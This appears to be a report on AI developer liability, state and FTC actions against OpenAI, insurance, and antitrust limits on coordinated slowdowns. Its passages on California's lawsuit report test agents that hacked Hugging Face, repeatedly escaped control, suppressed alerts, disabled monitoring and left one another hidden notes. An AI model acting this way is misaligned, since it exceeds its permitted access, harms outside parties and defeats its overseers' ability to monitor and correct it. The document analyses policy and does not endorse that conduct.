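A company is negligent if it takes less care than a reasonable company would and someone is harmed as a result. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm however careful it was. A public nuisance is conduct that unreasonably threatens the health or safety of the community. A government usually brings the nuisance suit, mainly to stop the conduct, so it doesn't have to add up each victim's losses first.

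In the example, the company chooses full safeguards under both negligence and strict liability, provided the court considers them reasonable. Its expected loss is $300 million under strict liability, because it still pays for the accidents that full safeguards fail to prevent. The expected loss falls to $210 million under negligence, because outsiders harmed in those accidents bear their own losses.

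Strict liability also affects how many risky tests a company runs. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes reasonable care doesn't pay for any harm its tests still cause, so it may run too many. A negligence case also requires the court to decide what counts as reasonable containment, and there is no agreed standard.

Florida used all three theories in a suit against OpenAI in June 2026, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The case concerns the safety of ChatGPT, whose customers can leave. Trout cites evidence that more liability sometimes has little or no effect on product safety. Liability should matter more for accidents that hurt people who are not customers, since markets do less to prevent those.

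### Companies that cannot pay

Liability works only if the company has enough money to pay. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company is judgment-proof if it could cause more harm than it can pay for.

Suppose a company worth $5 billion has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and a $100 million safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard would reduce the expected harm to society by $500 million. But the company can't lose more than the $5 billion it is worth, so the safeguard would reduce its own expected loss by only $25 million, and the company won't pay for it. The company would need at least $20 billion at stake before the safeguard made financial sense.

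Negligence handles this problem somewhat better than strict liability. Suppose the company in the three-level example can lose at most $4.5 billion. Under strict liability, its expected cost is $230 million with basic safeguards and $245 million with full ones, so it chooses basic safeguards. Under negligence, full safeguards also protect it from lawsuits, which lowers their expected cost to $210 million, so it chooses them.

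Having little money can also make safeguards effectively slightly cheaper, since a company that goes bankrupt would have lost the money it spent on them anyway. Trout explains that this effect is small for rare disasters. A 0.5% chance of bankruptcy lowers the effective price of a $100 million safeguard by only $500,000.

The largest developers could pay the damages from most accidents. Anthropic could in principle pay for the $100 billion disaster with the roughly $132 billion it held before its listing. OpenAI depends more on new investment, which might stop after a disaster. Market value is a poor guide to what victims could collect, because the share price would fall as soon as investors heard about the disaster.

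### Harm that courts may miss

Even a rich company may not have to pay if victims can't prove that it caused the harm. Hugging Face, for example, learned from OpenAI who had broken into its systems. If victims in the three-level example could prove their case only 40% of the time, the company would expect to lose $4.6 billion per accident, less than the $5 billion at which full safeguards become worth their price. US courts also often refuse to award negligence damages to strangers who have lost only money, which could rule out many claims after a cyberattack.

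Delayed harm has a similar effect. At a discount rate of 8% a year, a $10 billion payment due in 15 years counts as about $3.2 billion today. The executives who made the decision may also have collected their bonuses and left by then.

The worst disasters could be so large that nobody could collect the damages. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed charging companies extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become disasters. If there were 20 such accidents for every $100 billion disaster, an extra $5 billion for each accident would add up to the $100 billion that nobody could collect. But a court would have to estimate how likely each accident had been to become a disaster.

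### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, partly by misleading the public about how safely it tested its models. It also alleges that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. The complaint does not include a claim for negligence or strict liability.

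California says the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to the California Attorney General's press release, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and had assured the public that it had suitable safeguards. In the release, the state also accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents in internal deployment could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

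Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The number comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK points out that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Without a breakdown, the public can't tell how many of the incidents harmed anyone outside the company.

OpenAI's objection that the suit singles it out for an industry-wide problem is partly fair, since other developers also disclosed breaches, but a common practice can still be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for losses in a storm because their tugs had no working radios, even though most of the industry didn't supply them either.

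The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has told investigators. The complaint describes OpenAI's answers as public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies stonewalling. OpenAI says it briefed Bonta's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. The state points to a June break-in at an Australian government portal for health statistics.

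These are all allegations, and no ruling had been made public by early December. The claim about misleading statements may be easier to prove, because the state can compare what OpenAI published with what it did. Nuisance law developed around problems such as pollution and blocked roads, and it is less certain how a judge will apply it to software tests.

The state wants court orders that change how OpenAI operates, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from misconduct, and fines. The court orders may matter most. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow that a judge could require better monitoring of agents, and that the case could produce a fuller account of what happened. That account might never become public if the two sides settle before trial.

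Taking away profits may achieve little here because the test behind the July attack earned no money. The state would instead have to link OpenAI's revenue to the misleading statements.

California also has a financial interest in the companies it polices. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI investment, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The state sued one of them anyway, which is some evidence that it will enforce its laws against the industry, although an order that seriously slowed OpenAI would be a harder test.

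### How large the fines could be

California seeks a fine of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two named defendants, OpenAI and its Foundation. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation by both, the fines would total $400,000. The table compares this and other penalties with OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $50 billion.

| Penalty | Amount | Time OpenAI takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
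| California's lawsuit, if 80 incidents count once for each defendant | $400,000 | 4 minutes |
| Senate Bill 53, highest fine for one violation | $1 million | 10 minutes |
| EU AI Act, 3% of annual revenue | $1.5 billion | 11 days |
| Meta's 2026 settlement over harm to children, for comparison | $17 billion | 4 months |

The first figure could be far too low, because the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted a misleading statement once for each of a million Californians, the fines for two defendants could reach $5 billion. The Meta settlement, which Bonta reached with a large coalition of other attorneys general, was also much larger than the fine for any single violation. It required changes to the product and an independent auditor, so a settlement with OpenAI could include an outside check that state law doesn't yet require.

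The European Union can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If each month of delay costs OpenAI $420 million, as assumed earlier, a $1.5 billion fine would cost it more than delaying a model by three months. But a company that put the chance of such a fine at 25% would calculate an expected cost of $375 million, less than that of a one-month delay.

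The EU gained the power to impose these fines only in August 2026, and no fine is publicly known. It might also have trouble punishing a failure like the one in July, because the AI Act largely exempts research and testing of models before they reach the market. That exemption probably covers the prototype behind most of the attack.

### The Federal Trade Commission's probe

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating several AI organisations. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported in September that the FTC had opened the investigation earlier in the year. In October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. It asked for records on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety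 incidents and consumer harms*. Engadget reports, citing a source who spoke to Axios, that the commission also plans to question top executives.

The commission has previously sued companies for failing to take reasonable measures to protect customers' data. A similar case against an AI developer would resemble a negligence claim. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested a stricter rule, under which a developer that instructs an agent in a cybersecurity test would be liable for any harm the agent causes if the test leads to a hack. That would come close to strict liability for a test like ExploitGym, and OpenAI could not defend itself by showing that other developers ran similar tests.

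The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, but it can obtain an order and seek fines if the company breaks it. Myrow notes that its investigations can take years. States have moved faster. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and 15 states besides California have told the company to preserve its records of the attack.

*How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight states also sued OpenAI on October 14, each in its own courts. The states accuse the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe when its design put children and other vulnerable users at risk. Their suits could cost OpenAI more than California's case without giving it any reason to improve its sandboxes.

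### When insurance makes a company safer

A company with insurance has less reason to avoid accidents, because the insurer pays for them. Economists call this moral hazard. But insurers can encourage care by charging riskier companies more, making customers pay the first part of any loss, inspecting them, requiring certain safeguards, or refusing claims after gross negligence. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm overall when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

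If the law required the judgment-proof company in the earlier example to insure against the full $100 billion, a 1% risk would mean a premium of $1 billion, leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit. If the company bought the $100 million safeguard and the insurer could see that it worked, the premium would fall to $500 million, which gives the company a good reason to buy it. If the insurer couldn't tell whether the safeguard worked, the premium would stay at $1 billion and the company would save nothing. It would then have even less reason to buy the safeguard than it had without insurance, when buying it would have saved $25 million.

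The company would not buy this insurance voluntarily, because it would be paying for losses that would otherwise fall on others. A compulsory premium of $1 billion would take a fifth of the company's value, so it might have to give up the project. That could be the right result if the project is worth less than the risk it creates.

Insurers would also pay more for accurate audits than developers would. In the first worked example, a developer that underestimated its risk would gain only $10 million from an audit that led it to build basic safeguards. For an insurer covering the $9 billion of harm to others, the same audit would cut the expected payout by $540 million, from $900 million to $360 million.

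Other industries provide evidence on both sides:

- Car insurers jointly funded a research institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in a crash. A few large insurers could organise this much more easily than millions of drivers.
- Studies of environmental damage find that companies take less care when they can't pay for the harm they cause. One study, of oil and gas drillers, found that compulsory insurance improved outcomes.
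- Critics point to markets such as cybersecurity, where insurers have sometimes rewarded box-ticking or helped customers hide information from people who might sue. Insurers have also charged too little in order to win business.

Trout expects insurance to help most with rare, catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than customers, a description that fits a serious containment failure. He doesn't expect the market to provide this insurance unaided. He favours a law requiring the main developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through one specialised mutual, an insurer that its customers own. With only one insurer, there would be no rivals competing for customers by undercharging or inspecting less strictly. Each developer would also share the cost of the others' accidents, so it would have a reason to care about their containment.

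The law would forbid a developer from insuring itself through a company it alone owns, because the developer would still bear the risk. Trout's employer, an AI underwriter, could gain from such a law. A mutual insurer could also become too lenient, since the companies it inspects would own it. Nobody has a long record of AI disasters from which to calculate a premium.

Insurance cover is very small compared with such disasters. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for new risks from AI, though one person familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 0.3% of a $100 billion disaster. In November the newspaper reported that several large insurers had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI from business policies. Specialised insurers offer cover for everyday failures, such as a chatbot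 that gives a customer wrong information. These reports predate the 2026 breaches, which may have made insurers more cautious.

### Does liability encourage silence?

A company that expects to pay for every accident it admits has a reason to admit fewer. OpenAI told California how many times it had lost control of its agents, and the attorney general cited that number against the company in a press release. A developer that had never searched its records would have had no number to report. The state also uses OpenAI's past warnings about cyberattacks as evidence that the company could have foreseen one, so lawyers at other developers may advise against publishing such warnings.

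Suppose a developer discovers a break-in that no outsider has noticed. Reporting it would lead to $10 million in claims. If the developer stays silent, there is a 20% chance that someone will find out, so the expected cost is $2 million. For reporting to be cheaper, getting caught would have to cost more than $50 million, which means a penalty of more than $40 million on top of the claims.

The usual answer is to make reporting a legal duty with its own penalties. California's Senate Bill 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. But the maximum fine of $1 million is much too small to change the calculation above. And the law covers a loss of control mainly when it causes death or injury, so OpenAI may not have had to report the attack on Hugging Face. Protecting whistleblowers helps by making hidden incidents more likely to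 come out. If the chance of discovery rose from 20% to 80%, a penalty of $2.5 million would be enough.

A government can also investigate an accident separately from deciding who pays for it. In US aviation, people who sue for damages can't use the official crash investigators' report as evidence, but they can use many of the underlying facts. In September, 25 attorneys general asked Congress for a similar investigative system for AI, in which government investigators would have direct access to companies' records and publish their findings. As summarised by the California Attorney General, their letter does not propose keeping those findings out of court.

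## Agreements among competitors to slow down

Fines and lawsuits change what a single company gains by rushing. An agreement could change that for several companies at once, so each could spend more time on containment without losing customers to the others.

### What an agreement has to do

In the two-company example, each company gets 50 if both are careful and 10 if both are fast, so both would gain by agreeing to be careful. But a promise alone doesn't change these payoffs, so each company can still gain 10 by breaking the agreement, whatever its rival does.

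For the promise to hold, the agreement must define the forbidden act clearly enough for everyone to recognise a breach, somebody must have a good chance of noticing one, and the expected penalty must exceed the gain from breaching. Here the gain is 10, so if the chance of detection is 50%, the penalty must exceed 20. If the chance is 10%, the penalty must exceed 100, which is twice what a company earns when both are careful.

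Inaccurate inspections make cheating harder to deter. Suppose inspectors catch half of all breaches but also wrongly accuse a careful company 10% of the time. Cheating then raises the chance of punishment by only 40 percentage points. If a company gains 10 by cheating, the penalty has to exceed 25 to deter it, and a careful company expects to lose more than 2.5 despite complying.

A company that secretly kept training through a three-month pause might release its next model three months earlier, which would be worth $1.26 billion at the $420 million a month assumed above. With a 50% chance of detection, deterring this would take a penalty of more than $2.5 billion, about 2,500 times the maximum fine for one violation of California's Senate Bill 53.

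The chance of detecting a violation depends on what the agreement forbids. A limit on release dates would be easy to check, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. A rule about monitoring internal tests would be harder to check.

### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a detailed scheme in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). As Felstead summarises it, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models. Other developers, once notified, also pause work on similar models. Nobody publishes related research during the pause, and work resumes when the models meet certain safety thresholds.

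Under such a scheme, OpenAI's announcement in August 2026 that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities could have stopped similar work at Anthropic and Google, so OpenAI would not have fallen behind them by pausing. But the scheme could distort testing, because a company in the lead would have a reason to avoid tests its model might fail, while one far behind might welcome a failure that stopped everyone ahead of it. Pauses would also depend on what a model can do, so an escape from a sandbox would not trigger one unless the rules counted it as a failed test.

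Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, and Felstead assesses how each would fare under US antitrust law, which protects competition between companies:

| Version | What makes a developer pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among developers | Considerable |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's own contract with the same auditor | Uncertain, though objective tests by an independent auditor would help |
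| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | None |

Without a law, the legally safest agreement among developers to slow down is a non-binding one. A contract might not carry a penalty for breaking it either, because a court is unlikely to enforce a contract that violates antitrust law.

METR is the closest thing to a mutual auditor, since it has assignments inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. But neither company is publicly known to have promised to pause if METR finds a danger at the other.

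### Calls from inside the industry

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Some signatories held senior positions, so the letter is good evidence that people who make these decisions feel the pressure, but employees can't commit their companies to slowing down.

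Dario Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei did not expect voluntary cooperation to be enough. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes him as saying that regulating all US frontier companies was the most effective method, because it would also cover the unwilling ones.

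Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, publicly agreed with Amodei on the day the essay appeared. Altman added that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before starting work. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had on its own delayed a model over safety concerns.

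Zuckerberg's view has some support, since OpenAI and Anthropic have also delayed models without an agreement. The other three executives gave up little by agreeing with an essay, since none of their reported replies included a limit on training or a penalty for exceeding one.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page in which the companies agree to have:

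- Safeguards that monitor models during training and deployment, and prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems.
- An internal team that makes sure the monitoring works and fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor that checks the same things.
- An independent committee of the board that oversees the team and the auditor.

The first commitment is close to a promise of containment. But like OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, it may not cover tests of unreleased models, such as the test that led to the July attack.

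The Accord does not require anyone to slow down. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), but it has no formal means of enforcement. In the two-company example, it would describe careful behaviour and appoint someone to look for breaches, but impose no penalty for them. The companies also hire their own auditors, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did.

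Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the commitments legal force. The Accord only suggests that this may make sense "over time".

The signatories' main public step since then has been to agree on a timetable, which at least lets outsiders check whether they meet its deadlines. They met officials on December 3, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is supposed to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will set up its monitoring by the end of December. The companies have also committed to having minimum internal standards by the end of January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

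Also on December 3, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors judging whether a company makes a proper effort to obey the law when it uses AI. The memo cites the Accord but creates "no new legal obligations", according to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026). Prosecutors may give a company credit for serious precautions, even if those precautions fail, and for detecting a problem early and reporting it. This slightly reduces the temptation to hide an escape. But the credit helps only a company that might face criminal charges, and according to the memo, unplanned AI behaviour does not by itself make a company criminally liable.

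### What rivals may tell each other

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they normally treat agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output as illegal in themselves, whatever the reasons for them.

Most communication between competitors about containment is probably lawful. Felstead thinks sharing incident reports, testing one another's models and jointly building models for safety tests are unlikely to raise serious concerns. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. If OpenAI had told its rivals in May 2026 that agents were leaving each other notes on a shared server, the rivals could have looked for the same behaviour without learning anything about OpenAI's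 prices or plans.

Developers already have a nonprofit for such exchanges, the Frontier Model Forum. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It funds safety research, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about risks, though few details of how they do this are public. OpenAI's head of global policy said in mid-September that the company had also been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

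Exchanging information carries more antitrust risk when it helps companies predict how their rivals will compete. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* puts talks about release dates, model capabilities and spending on training in this category. Companies that want to pause together may need to discuss these same topics so that each knows what the others are giving up.

A joint delay is riskier still. If two developers agree to hold back their models for three months, customers get less than they would have under competition, and a court may treat the delay as an ordinary agreement to limit output. A safety motive might not protect the developers. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to accept public safety as a justification for engineers' ban on competitive bidding. However, Felstead notes that courts sometimes apply the rule of reason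 to unfamiliar arrangements, or when a product could not exist without some cooperation, as with sports teams that have to agree on the rules of the game.

Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google on September 18, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow down. The subscribers argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. According to Huamani, they object only to companies agreeing to slow down, not to a company slowing down on its own.

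The plaintiffs will have to prove there was an agreement, and public praise for an essay is weak evidence of one. But people who win antitrust cases can normally collect three times their losses, so even a weak claim may make companies cautious. The Accord could add to the risk, because it commits the signatories to meet regularly and set standards. A voluntary accord does not protect the companies the way a law requiring those standards would.

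### What an exemption would change

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Such a waiver might not cover an agreement to delay a model. By early October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

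The government could offer several kinds of protection:

- **Guidance.** In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC explained that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. They could publish a similar statement about AI. It would not stop private lawsuits, though courts might find it persuasive.
- **A review of one plan.** Companies can describe a proposed arrangement to the Justice Department and ask whether it would challenge it.
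- **A change to the law on joint research.** A 1993 act guarantees that courts will judge joint research by the rule of reason, and lets companies that register a project limit any damages to actual losses. It excludes limits on output. Felstead suggests amending it to allow temporary pauses in response to specific dangers.
- **An exemption for safety information.** Felstead favours a draft bill by the Law Reform Institute that would protect exchanges meant to prevent, investigate or reduce the risks of frontier models.

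Officials have been cautious. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in September that he was considering updating the 2014 guidance and would meet any frontier developer with a concern, though none had yet asked. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson was more hostile, saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from competition.

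Companies now have less official advice on cooperating with competitors. In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on the subject, and by early December 2026 there was no public sign of replacement guidelines for AI. The Justice Department's new memo is about criminal conduct and compliance.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, surveyed antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance. That fits what containment needs, because developers can probably share most of the useful information already, and guidance would reassure their lawyers. Only a joint delay clearly needs more than guidance. An exemption would make an agreement to delay legal but wouldn't make anyone keep it. A legal requirement to delay could both remove the antitrust problem and set a penalty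 for not complying.

### Nuclear operators and chemical companies

US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. They feared that another accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

INPO sends teams that include staff from other plants to inspect each plant about every two years. It grades the plants, and the operators' chief executives learn one another's grades. Poor grades can raise insurance premiums. Federal law also makes all operators contribute to the cost of an accident if the damage exceeds the plant's own insurance.

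INPO is also backed by a regulator. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board for changes, and top executives left the following year.

The chemical industry had a similar reason to act. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and in 1988 the main US trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental principles that its members had to adopt. At first the programme had no compulsory outside inspections and no real penalties. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members and found that members were improving more slowly.

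This shows that a public commitment can be a poor guide to performance when a company can join for the good publicity and change little. It does not prove that membership made companies dirtier, since members and non-members may have differed in other ways. The association later made outside certification compulsory.

| | Nuclear operators | Early Responsible Care | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
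| Number of companies | Dozens | More than 100 | Six signed the Accord |
| Inspections | Regular, with staff from other plants | None required | Outside auditors due under the Accord |
| Shared cost of accidents | Reputation, regulation and damages | Reputation and regulation | Reputation and regulation |
| Penalty for poor safety | Higher premiums, pressure from peers, possible shutdown | None in practice | None under the Accord |
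| Rivals for customers? | Mostly not when INPO began | Yes | Yes |

There are few enough AI developers that they can watch one another, and each can suffer from a rival's accident, a risk Anthropic has warned its investors about. The Accord could also give developers auditors, which early Responsible Care lacked. But unlike nuclear operators, AI developers don't share the damages from one another's accidents, and they have no regulator like the one that can shut a nuclear plant. They also compete much more directly than nuclear operators did in 1979, when most were local monopolies with little to lose by showing visitors how their plants worked.

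The shared damages would be the easiest condition to copy, through a mutual insurer of the kind Trout proposes.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a better precedent for common containment standards than for a slowdown. It never asked its members to produce less electricity, and a safer plant could often produce more because it had fewer unplanned shutdowns.

### A cartel of leading companies

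A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to limit competition to earn more. In the two-company example, both companies are better off when both are careful, but the payoffs don't show why. The companies may gain by avoiding accidents, which also benefits the public, or by charging more and spending less on research, which comes at their customers' expense.

OpenAI is expected to use about $45 billion in cash this year. A joint slowdown could save the company a lot of money even if it made no model safer, so the leaders' support for one is weak evidence that it would improve safety. Competitors also cooperate more easily when doing so protects their income. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) cites an April 2026 report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models.

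The American Conservative argues that rules the leading companies help write would also crush smaller rivals. If compliance cost $50 million a year, OpenAI would spend 0.1% of its revenue on it, but a company with $100 million in revenue would spend half. Rules that applied only to frontier models would spare most start-ups, but not those trying to catch up with the leaders. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" and argues that companies can hold safety talks without one.

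These are good reasons to distrust a general agreement to slow down. They apply less to a narrow agreement that specifies a safeguard and lets each company release its model as soon as an outsider judges that the safeguard is working. Companies would not need to discuss prices or customers, and newcomers could join on the same terms. If the leading companies refused such an agreement but still wanted a joint delay, there would be much more reason to suspect a cartel.

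### Rivals outside the agreement

An agreement among US companies would not bind Chinese developers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes China Daily, a state newspaper, calling the proposal a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". It also notes that Amodei wrote in his essay that he wanted to slow China's progress and widen the US lead. That aim makes it harder to persuade China to join in global cooperation, the third step he proposes.

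In the two-company example, a company whose rival stays outside the agreement and keeps rushing gets 0 by being careful and 10 by being fast. A penalty could still stop the company from cheating if it signed, but it would have no reason to sign. The signatories are better off if the outsider is far behind. If they lead by six months, they can pause for three and still be ahead, but they can't do this repeatedly.

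Some developers publish their models' weights. A joint pause could delay publication, but developers cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, even if they all agree to.

The objection that some companies won't join is much weaker against an agreement on containment than against an agreement to slow down. A company can prevent its own accidents whatever outsiders such as DeepSeek do, and monitoring slows its work only a little.

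### The president's refusal

A legal requirement would solve several of these problems, but the US president does not want to slow AI. Trump in September called fears that AI would take over the world a "HOAX", and he described the Accord as "tremendous self-policing". Without his support, companies can only pause voluntarily, which binds nobody, or make private agreements, which may be illegal.

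Congress could try to act without the president. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and have promised more oversight of AI companies. Crowell & Moring reports that Congress is already considering the FRONTIER Act, which would cover companies' risk management and outside evaluation. But overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. With at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, Democrats would need up to 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.
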